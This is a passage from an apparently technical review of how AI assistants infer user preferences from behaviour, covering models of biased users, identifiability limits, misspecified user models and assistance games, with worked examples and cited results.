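The comparison model is noisily rational in the mazes and the color game. In chess, it is a stronger model that adjusts how far players explore beyond the moves that look most promising.

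The large gain in the mazes came from simulated players who reasoned exactly as the budget model assumes. With people, accuracy improved very little or not at all. The inferred budgets were more informative. The weakest players in the color game appeared to use words literally, while stronger ones sometimes reasoned about how the listener would understand them. In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The budgets therefore seem to measure something real about how people think. But the chess test assumed that every player wants to win, so it doesn't show that budgets help an assistant discover unknown preferences.

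Other researchers model limits on attention. A driver from southern California may have learned to ignore ice on the road, and an assistant that sees them drive over it should not conclude that they want to skid. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that drivers plan well around the objects they attend to and ignore the rest. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to infer those biases from the drivers' routes. They could infer a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers usually attended to parked cars despite the bias. The biases that would do the most damage if they took effect may therefore be the hardest for an assistant to detect.

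Imperfect memory can also make sensible people look irrational. *More Than Irrational* (2025), by Yifan Zhu, Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski, infers a user's memory limits from their actions. It assumes that both the user and the assistant know how the environment works, and Zhu, Katt and Kaski doubt that the memory model in their experiments is rich enough for realistic users. Most of this research also assumes that the user's way of choosing stays fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning.

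### How much a wrong user model matters

The complexity these models add is worthwhile only if a better user model leads to noticeably better inferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this by simulating people with eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. Each departure changes one part of the calculation of long-run values, such as the discount factor or the probabilities of different outcomes. Because the people were simulated, the researchers knew the true rewards and could measure how much probability Bayes' rule assigned to those rewards.

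In 20 randomly generated decision problems, seven of eight departures from perfect rationality made a person's behavior more informative than perfectly rational behavior, at least at some strength, provided that the assistant knew exactly how the person deviated. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

Random mistakes can show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A perfectly rational person who prefers A to B always chooses A, whether A is better by $1 or by $4. A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when A is better by $4, so an observer who sees enough choices can infer how much better A is.

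Short-sightedness can similarly help reveal a user's preferences. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the maneuver revealed almost nothing about the driver's preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. An assistant with the correct user model typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50 percent after watching the short-sighted driver, compared with about 25 percent, the same as guessing, after watching the far-sighted one.

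These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the assistant assumed that biased people were noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality wrongly infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the distant one.

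An approximate model was often enough. In many of the simulations, an assistant that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. An approximate model is also enough in the donut example. A more general discounting formula divides each value by 1 + k × delay, and the calculations above used k = 1. An assistant that wrongly assumed k = 0.5 would infer that the salad is worth between 8.4 and 12. With k = 2, the range would be 9.4 to 30. Both ranges contain the true value of 10 and lie above the donut's value.

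The type of bias may be hard to identify. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user with a certain fixed bias in how they perceive outcomes can act exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a slightly wrong user model can cause severe errors in the worst case. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal, they can construct a user who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose preferences the assistant gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the user deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

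They also prove a more encouraging result for cases where behavior depends on preferences in a sufficiently regular way. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. In these cases, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the user's real behavior and the assumed behavior, so a better user model guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The regularity condition seems natural, but they found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

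Their experiments fit the encouraging result. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to the future, and small errors in the user model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an assistant that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved as the researchers made the user model more like the real players.

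This was a fairly easy test. The assistant had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The "real" behavior came from a program trained to imitate all ten players together, and the researchers improved the user model by mixing in more and more of that program. Developers who don't know how their users actually behave can't improve a model so directly.

The two sets of findings are compatible because assuming noisy rationality is often a large error. At the door of the donut shop, the noisily rational model with the person's true values assigns a 1.8 percent probability to something the person does every day. When the model's predictions are that far from the person's behavior, the guarantee from Hong and colleagues allows a large error in the inferred preferences.

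### Users who can only partly evaluate a proposal

Many assistants now make proposals, such as edits to a document or program, that the user accepts or rejects. A user may reject a good proposal because checking it would take too much effort. A programmer might turn down a rewrite of an entire program but accept a small fix, even if the rewrite would be better. An assistant that assumes users can judge any proposal would wrongly conclude that the programmer dislikes the rewritten version.

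Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, developed a model of such users. It extends the noisily rational choice rule with a cost of evaluation:

probability of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × (gain − ρ × distance²)))

The gain is how much more the user values the proposed version than the current one. The distance is how far the proposal departs from the current version, and ρ measures how hard this user finds it to evaluate large changes. In the main experiments the distance is squared, so a change twice as large is four times as hard to evaluate. The assistant does not initially know ρ, λ or the user's preferences, and infers all three from which proposals the user accepts or rejects.

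A rejection can be very informative about ρ. Responses to small changes reveal little about it because everyone can evaluate them easily, and responses to enormous changes reveal little because almost everyone rejects them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the most informative proposal is between these extremes and is one the user is more likely to reject than accept. In their example, λ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the gain equals the distance. The user is equally likely to accept or reject at a distance of 2, but the response is most informative at about 3, where the user accepts less than one time in five.

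The researchers tested the model with simulated users on a map. A shared corridor of two steps leads to four branches of four steps each, and the user secretly wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant can make five proposals, each for any point on the map. The user moves there if they accept and stays put otherwise.

In the main setting, λ is 1 and ρ is 0.3. The end of the right branch is worth 9.5 to the user and lies six steps from the start. A jump straight there carries an evaluation penalty of 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, so the user accepts it only 21 percent of the time. A point halfway along the branch is worth 5.5 and lies four steps from the start, and the user accepts a jump there 67 percent of the time. From that point, the user accepts the remaining two steps 94 percent of the time. An assistant that knows the right branch therefore does much better by proposing the journey in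 two parts.

Zhu and colleagues' planner looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what it would learn from the user's first response. They also tested it on a shorter task designed to reward such learning, in which the assistant can make only two proposals. The assistant can suggest one of two goals immediately, or first suggest an intermediate point whose acceptance or rejection helps reveal which goal the user prefers. The table shows how often each planner led the user to the preferred goal, over 200 runs per task.

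| Planner | Map with four branches | Two-proposal task |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one proposal ahead, assumes an average user | 20.0% | not tested |
| Looks one proposal ahead, learns the user's ρ and λ | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| Looks two ahead, ignores what the first response would reveal | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| Looks two ahead, plans for what the first response would reveal | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Looks two ahead, knows the user exactly | 99.0% | 99.5% |

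On the map with four branches, the proposed planner succeeded more than twice as often as the two planners that looked only one proposal ahead. Those two kept suggesting distant points that the user nearly always rejected. The advantage depended on evaluation being difficult. With ρ at 0.18, the proposed planner did no better than the stronger of the two.

Planning around what the assistant will learn raised success by 26 percentage points in the task designed for it, but on the map a simpler planner that skipped this step did 25 points better. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals on the map already reveal the user's preferences, so planning to learn them is partly redundant. This explains why the planning didn't help, but not why the proposed planner did so much worse.

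These tests used only simulated users, who followed the same formula that the assistant assumed. Distance was also easy to measure by counting the steps between two points. In a real program, a one-line change that affects many other parts may be harder to check than a long change that affects only one, so an assistant would first have to learn what makes a proposal hard for its user to evaluate.

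## What behavior cannot reveal, even with unlimited data

Observing a user for longer corrects the errors that come from having seen only a few choices, but it can't distinguish between sets of preferences that would produce the same behavior. Preferences are identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would narrow the possibilities to one set. A user's preferences are generally not identifiable from behavior alone, and how much this matters depends on the source of the ambiguity.

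### Three sources of ambiguity

The choice of units, such as dollars or cents, creates a harmless ambiguity. Amin and Singh remove it by rescaling every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They make an exception for people who value everything equally. Any behavior is optimal for such a person, so no observation can rule out indifference. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right answer only when the user has preferences.

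A more serious ambiguity comes from seeing the user in too few situations. Suppose a responder who never makes mistakes rejects $2 out of $10 and accepts $3. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, α must lie between 1/3 and 3/4, and repeating the same two offers would never narrow this range. An offer of $2.50 would narrow it, because the responder accepts that offer only if α is below 0.5.

Amin and Singh prove that varying the situation works in general for users who choose optimally. If an observer can put the user in any environment that has the same states but different consequences for each action, it can recover the whole reward function, apart from its units, using a small (logarithmic) number of environments. If only some environments are available, the observer can do nearly as well as possible by always picking the one that would reveal the most.

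The last source of ambiguity is not knowing the user model. The range for α above depends on the responder always picking the option they prefer. Without an assumption of this kind, any value of α could explain the responder's choice on each further offer.

### Any reward function can explain any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann call the user model a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and produces a policy p(R). The assistant sees only the policy and has to work out both p and R. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, they assume that the assistant knows what the user would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

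"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π for every reward function.

Suppose a responder gets whole-dollar offers from $1 to $5 out of $10, always rejects $1 and $2, and always accepts the rest. The table lists six explanations for this behavior and, for each one, what an assistant would do with a $2 offer if it tried to give the responder what they would want if that explanation were true.

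| Responder | What they want | How they choose | Assistant's response to $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-lover | Money, minus half of any shortfall | The best option | Reject |
| Reversed fairness-lover | The exact opposite | The worst option | Accept |
| Money-lover | As much money as possible | The worst option below $3, the best from $3 up | Accept |
| Person of habit | Nothing | A fixed rule: reject below $3 | Either |
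| Rule-lover | One point for each time they follow the rule | The highest immediate reward | Reject |
| Rule-hater | Minus one point for each time they follow the rule | The lowest immediate reward | Accept |

A money-lover who always picks the worst option would also reject $2, but would not accept $3. Seeing both choices lets the assistant rule out that person, but not the more complicated money-lover in the table.

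Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three explanations degenerate. These explanations exist for every policy, because each copies the whole policy into either the planner or the reward function.

An assistant that cannot choose between such explanations also cannot protect its user from large losses. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that the assistant follows:

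largest regret of π under any R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy under any R

To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, along with its negative. Any improvement under one is an equal loss under the other, so every policy falls short of the best by at least half the gap under at least one of them. For example, an assistant that flips a coin to decide whether to accept the $2 offer forgoes an average of $1 if the user wants money, and gives the user an average of $1 they don't want if they prefer to avoid it.

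Ramachandran and Amir showed that an assistant uncertain about a user's reward function can act on the average reward function under its posterior. But if each reward function is as probable as its reverse, that average is zero everywhere and gives the assistant no guidance.

### Preferring simple explanations

Most of the explanations in the table sound contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule them out. In other areas of machine learning, such a preference is usually enough to get around similar theorems that no method can learn without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

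Running a planner on a compatible reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Explaining the behavior as habit takes only that program and an instruction to ignore the reward function. Explaining it as a desire to follow the policy takes the program and a few lines that award a point for following it. Both are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

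A sensible explanation of a person's behavior probably has to be longer, because it must also describe which of their choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. Even knowing how a person would act in every situation may not be enough to identify their mistakes, since people disagree about what counts as one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, participants sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

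This part of the case is a conjecture supported by indirect evidence, but the problem of reversed preferences does not depend on it. Changing the fairness-lover into the reversed fairness-lover takes two minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner. So even if the true explanation were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple.

The argument does depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol and all others are very long. But they would have to know the true explanation first, so this does not help an assistant find it.

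Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate explanations remain among the simplest even when a program's running time counts as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But an explanation that uses the person of habit for half of the situations and the rule-lover for the rest would still meet this requirement.

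### Assumptions about people

People work out what others want all the time, and their answers often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They call these "normative assumptions" and propose building a small set of them into AI systems.

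Even weak assumptions can narrow down the possible explanations of the responder's behavior. If people mostly choose what they want, the responder is not a reversed fairness-lover or a rule-hater. If people rarely care about following a rule for its own sake, the responder is probably not a rule-lover either. But behavior cannot confirm these assumptions, and a developer who builds in a wrong one may never see a choice that contradicts it.

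Assuming that people are rational is not always enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds two kings. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind. Going by the cards alone, that is one of 990 hands he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, either of which ends the game, and she calls.

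Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a hand of poker. She may want money and expect to win based on the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is rational for both.

Other evidence could help, such as watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this kind of evidence would reveal a real person's motive in practice, but point out that the observer would already be relying on many normative assumptions.

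If the assistant asks Alice what she wants, her answer is also behavior, and the theorem holds even if the assistant knows everything she would say in every situation. To learn from her answer, the assistant must assume something about when people tell the truth. That assumption is risky here because people often hide both their poker strategies and their romantic interests. It is much safer for the traveler from the first section, who has no reason to lie about disliking layovers. Speech is therefore most useful when users know what they want and have nothing to gain by hiding it.

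A third possibility is to look at how Alice reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that could play her hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read Alice's program would know what she wanted, if its variables meant what their names suggest. A human brain has no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out what its activity represents.

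Normative assumptions also determine which behavior counts as evidence. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they like the products, but the purchases are equally consistent with the advertisements having led people to act against their preferences. To tell these explanations apart, the system needs an assumption about which kinds of influence make people's choices worse.

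### What the standard user models leave undetermined

Researchers usually assume one of a few standard user models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly what unlimited data leaves undetermined under three of them, assuming the chosen model is correct.

If the user always chooses optimally, the assistant learns only which actions are best. A noisily rational user reveals more, because they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But two kinds of change to the reward function still have no effect on behavior.

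Potential shaping is one way to change a reward function without changing the user's behavior. It adds reward at one step and takes back an amount of equal discounted value later. Suppose a user's discount factor is 0.9, and we add 90 to the reward for entering some state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. On entering, the user values the change at 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so they behave exactly as before.

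The other change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action. If an action has two equally likely results, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5. In these models the user cares only about the average, so they behave the same way in both cases.

The table also covers maximum causal entropy, a model related to maximum-entropy IRL in which the user gets a bonus for varied behavior. The last column lists errors in the user model that still let the assistant rank all policies correctly.

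| Assumed user model | What unlimited data leaves undetermined | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Everything except which actions are best | None |
| Noisily rational | Loans and redistribution | A wrong λ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Loans and redistribution | A wrong weight on the bonus |

Neither loans nor redistribution changes the ranking of policies in the environment where the assistant learned. An assistant with the correct noisily rational model can therefore safely use any reward function consistent with the observed behavior, as long as it stays in that environment. The strongest reply to worries about ambiguity is that the assistant doesn't need to know the true reward function if every remaining candidate leads to the same action.

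The reply is weaker when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid. A person who tries to step right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Steps left, up and down slip in the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right, and another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 for a step to the right. If each function reverses its values for squares on the left and gives nothing for the squares directly above and below, they also agree about every other step, so no behavior on this grid can distinguish them. On a dry grid, where people always land where they intend, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

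Skalse and Abate prove that if the way actions lead to results changes at all, the reward functions that fit the observed behavior still include two that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment. This holds whatever behavior the assistant has observed.

The responder in the first table shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The fairness-lover and the rule-lover would respond the same way to every offer in the original game. In the earlier variation, where a rejection pays each player $2, the fairness-lover would reject an offer of $3, but the rule-lover would still accept it.

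This matters because an inferred reward function is supposed to work better than copying the user when the environment is new. Amin and Singh's result suggests that data from varied environments can reduce the problem. An assistant that had watched the person on both the slippery grid and the dry one could tell the two reward functions apart.

### When a wrong user model leads to wrong preferences

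Real people do not fit any of these models exactly, so Skalse and Abate also asked which differences between the assumed user and the real one are harmless. Many are harmless if the assistant assumes noisy rationality and stays in the environment where it learned. Suppose that in every situation the user is most likely to take the best action but might take any other. The assistant will then find a reward function with the right best policy for that environment, even if the user's mistakes follow a completely different pattern from the one it assumes.

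This makes the normative assumption fairly weak, because people can make all kinds of mistakes as long as they choose the best option more often than any other. But some people don't meet even this condition. For example, the person in the previous section prefers the salad but stops for a donut every day.

In theory, a wrong λ is harmless as long as the assistant's formula lets the overall scale of the user's preferences vary. If a user's real λ is 2 and the assistant assumes 1, it infers that everything matters to the user twice as much as it does, but the ranking of options stays the same. The Fehr–Schmidt formula fixes the scale by setting the weight on the player's own money at 1, so a wrong λ distorts the estimate of α instead. For example, a responder with α = 0.5 and λ = 2 accepts $3 about 88 percent of the time and $2 about 12 percent of the time. An assistant that assumes λ = 1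 would infer an α of 0.25 from the responses to $3 and 0.67 from the responses to $2. If it also estimated the weight on money, it would find a weight of 2 on money and 1 on the shortfall, which is the correct ratio.

Errors in the discount factor are much more dangerous. Suppose the assistant assumes 0.9 and the user's real discount factor is 0.89. The assistant can't rule out a reward function that includes a loan, adding 9,000 now and subtracting 10,000 one step later, because at 0.9 the two amounts cancel out. At the user's real discount factor, the loan is worth 9,000 − 8,900 = 100. The loan can be any size, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove the same for small errors about how actions lead to results. An experimenter can vary the environment but not the user's discount factor.

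These results seem to conflict with those of Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors in the user model usually led to small errors in the inferred reward. One reason is that the two groups measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues used the squared difference between the inferred and true rewards, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, a noisily rational responder with λ = 1 accepts an offer 50.25 percent of the time if accepting is better by one cent and 49.75 percent if it is worse by one cent, so a tiny error in the observed frequency would reverse the inferred preference.

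Skalse and Abate's measure ignores how strong preferences are, so it counts this reversal as the largest possible error, even though the user is almost indifferent and would hardly notice. The result about discount factors is more worrying because it also applies to users with strong preferences.

The other reason for the difference is that Skalse and Abate study the worst case over all possible reward functions, including ones with enormous hidden loans, while Hong and colleagues' simulated users had ordinary goals. An assistant can avoid many of the worst cases by considering fewer reward functions. For example, a traveler's utility function that counts only the fare and layover hours cannot include loans. Skalse and Abate confirm that some of their negative results disappear under such restrictions, but only if the user's true preferences are among those the assistant considers. If this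 traveler also cares about legroom, that formula cannot describe their preferences correctly, however much data the assistant has.

### Users whose plans change over time

Even an exact user model may not be enough for people whose preferences shift as a reward gets closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterward 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, as in the donut example.

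Before joining, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once they are a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Suppose an assistant knows that its user is naive, and knows exactly how they discount and how noisy their choices are. The user buys a gym membership and goes home. A second user would behave the same way if they valued owning a membership at 1, exercising at −1, and the benefits of exercise at nothing. Buying would then have a value of 1 and exercising −1, just as before. The two users would make every choice in this situation with the same probabilities, so the assistant could not learn which one it was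 helping, however long it watched.

The difference matters if the assistant plans with an ordinary discount factor, such as 0.9, to help its user stick to long-term goals. Exercising is then worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 under the original values, so the assistant should encourage it, but only −1 under the alternative values, so the assistant should leave the user alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, unless the assistant's discounting matches the user's over the first step. Here, that would require a discount factor of 0.5. Even then, the problem can occur in some environments, because exponential and hyperbolic discounting differ at longer delays.

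The proof concerns a single environment, so observing the user in a new situation can still help reveal their preferences. If a gym that is about to close offered memberships on the same terms, someone who wanted the benefits of exercise would probably decline, while someone who just liked being a member would probably join. Asking the user whether they want to get fitter would also help, if they answer honestly.

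Even if the assistant knows the user's values, it does not know which plan to support. Before joining a gym, the user wants to exercise, but once there they want to go home. Both preferences are the user's own, and the assistant's designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

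## Users who adapt to an assistant that is learning from them

Users who know that an assistant is learning from their choices have a reason to choose differently, because those choices affect what it does later. The user models described so far assume that being learned from doesn't change how people behave. But a user may do a task less efficiently to teach an assistant that shares their goals, or may gain by hiding their preferences from one whose goals conflict with theirs.

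### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the assistance game, formally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for cases where the user and the assistant share the same interests. It extends the Markov decision process to two players, who can both see the state. The reward function depends on a parameter θ, which is drawn at the start from a prior that both players know, but only the user learns its value. At each step both players act, and both receive the reward for the result under θ. Since the assistant earns exactly what the user earns, it does best by finding out θ, and the user does best by helping, so the designers do not have to reward teaching or learning separately. Teaching and learning can take many forms, including questions from the assistant.

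A game about office supplies shows why a user might teach an assistant. Each paperclip is worth θ to the user and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The user goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the user slightly prefers staples. Suppose also that the assistant is literal, meaning it assumes the user makes whatever is worth most at that moment.

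| User makes | Worth now | Assistant infers | Assistant makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The user gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. The same reasoning applies to any user with a weak enough preference. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. Making one of each is therefore better for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554, although a user who ignored the assistant would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

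An assistant that expects the user to teach it draws different conclusions from the same actions than one that doesn't. When the user makes one of each, it infers that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. When the user makes two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.446, rather than just below 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated users who steered a robot around a grid while it learned which areas were valuable. A user who ignored the robot went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching user visited the other good areas as well. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from teaching users chose better actions afterward. The advantage was largest when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the user's choices. If it assumed almost none, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the user could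 not signal the difference between them.

Unlike most people, the simulated teachers knew how the robot would interpret each move. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it well, since teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns. Optimal play in an assistance game also requires the user and assistant to agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

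### When one side teaches and the other reads literally

An assistant usually can't tell whether its user is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it does more harm to treat a teaching user as literal or a literal user as a teacher.

In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a teaching person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

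Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability to two thirds. A robot that expects the person to be teaching it becomes certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

If the person is teaching, the literal robot is too cautious, but more evidence corrects this. A second walk on the pavement raises its estimate to 80 percent, and a third raises it to 89 percent. If the person is literal but the robot expects teaching, the robot may become certain of something false. When the person crosses the grass the next day, the robot has no hypothesis left that fits both walks.

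Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in every game in which both players receive the same payoff. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the pairs are:

1. A teaching user and an assistant that expects teaching
2. A teaching user and a literal assistant
3. A literal user and a literal assistant
4. A literal user and an assistant that expects teaching

The proof has three steps. Pair 1 does at least as well as pair 2 because an assistant that expects teaching responds as well as possible to a teaching user. Pair 2 does at least as well as pair 3 because teaching is defined as doing at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal user would. Pair 3 does at least as well as pair 4 because a literal assistant responds as well as possible to a literal user.

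They then tested the ordering on recordings of 60 people moving through grids of colored tiles. Each of three colors was either safe or deducted two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The original experimenters had told some participants that another person would learn from their path, and had paid them extra for that learner's points. As the proof predicts, an assistant that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than a literal assistant did with people who were teaching. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the one that expected teaching when people were trying to teach. The proof predicts the opposite, though the difference was not statistically significant.

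Differences between people are part of the explanation. Among the people trying to teach, only 70 percent fit the teaching model better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, accuracy fell to 90 percent for the assistant that expected teaching and hardly changed for the literal assistant. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, who must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

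Giving the assistant a model that predicted people's moves more accurately did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictive model can even lead to worse inferences. Suppose three users prefer trains and six prefer planes. One train-lover and two plane-lovers ask to see both prices, and the rest book what they prefer. Model A correctly assumes that a third of each group asks for both prices. Model B wrongly assumes that two thirds of plane-lovers do. If the assistant starts with equal priors for the two preferences, then after a user asks for both prices, model A gives even odds, while model B gives a two-thirds probability that the user prefers planes. Model B's inference is correct, since two of the three people who asked prefer planes, because its error cancels out the error in the prior. Designers therefore can't choose a user model only by how well it predicts behavior.

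### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A user and an assistant who meet repeatedly could work out a shared understanding as they go. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms for this with a proven guarantee. In their version of the game, each of T rounds has three steps:

1. The user learns their preference for this round, which may differ from the last one, and acts.
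2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees how large it was.

The measure of success is assistance regret, which compares what the pair earned with what a good fixed arrangement would have earned:

assistance regret = (1 − 1/e) × reward of the best fixed pair of policies − reward earned

The best fixed pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most reward over all T rounds. The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, so if regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least 63 percent of the best pair's average or gets arbitrarily close to that level.

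With the basic algorithms, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the user and assistant share a codebook from the start, the rate improves to T^(1/2), which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The table shows the average shortfall per round at these rates, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | T^(3/4) ÷ T | T^(1/2) ÷ T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

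The codebook lets the user announce a new arrangement with a short series of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover the change by trial and error. The user's algorithm therefore changes its plan rarely, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the plan changes.

The factor of 0.63 comes from the difficulty of choosing a good arrangement. With ten possible preferences, five user actions and five assistant actions, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Suppose a user has only two buttons, and the assistant can book many different trips, each of which suits some of the user's moods. The user and assistant need to assign one trip to each button so that together the trips suit as many moods as possible. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem. Each added trip helps less when the existing ones already suit many moods, and efficient methods use this to guarantee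 63 percent of the best result. Guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to assistance games: no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable.

The guarantee also requires that preferences do not react to past play. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the user has two signals, and the user and assistant score one point whenever the assistant identifies the preference. In hindsight, a fixed code that leaves out the rarest preference is right at least two thirds of the time. But with two signals, the assistant can identify at most two of the preferences more than half the time, so an opponent who knows how the pair has played so far can always pick one that they will identify no more than half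 the time. The pair then falls behind the best fixed code by at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

Real users' preferences do change in response to past interactions, as when someone tires of a restaurant that the assistant keeps booking, but they don't change in whatever way would most confuse the assistant. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee without showing that assistants must fail with real users. The more serious practical limitation is that the user must follow an algorithm too. The assistant's algorithm is simple and uses only the user's actions and the resulting rewards, but the user must compute a joint plan for both players.

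### A user who gains by misleading the assistant

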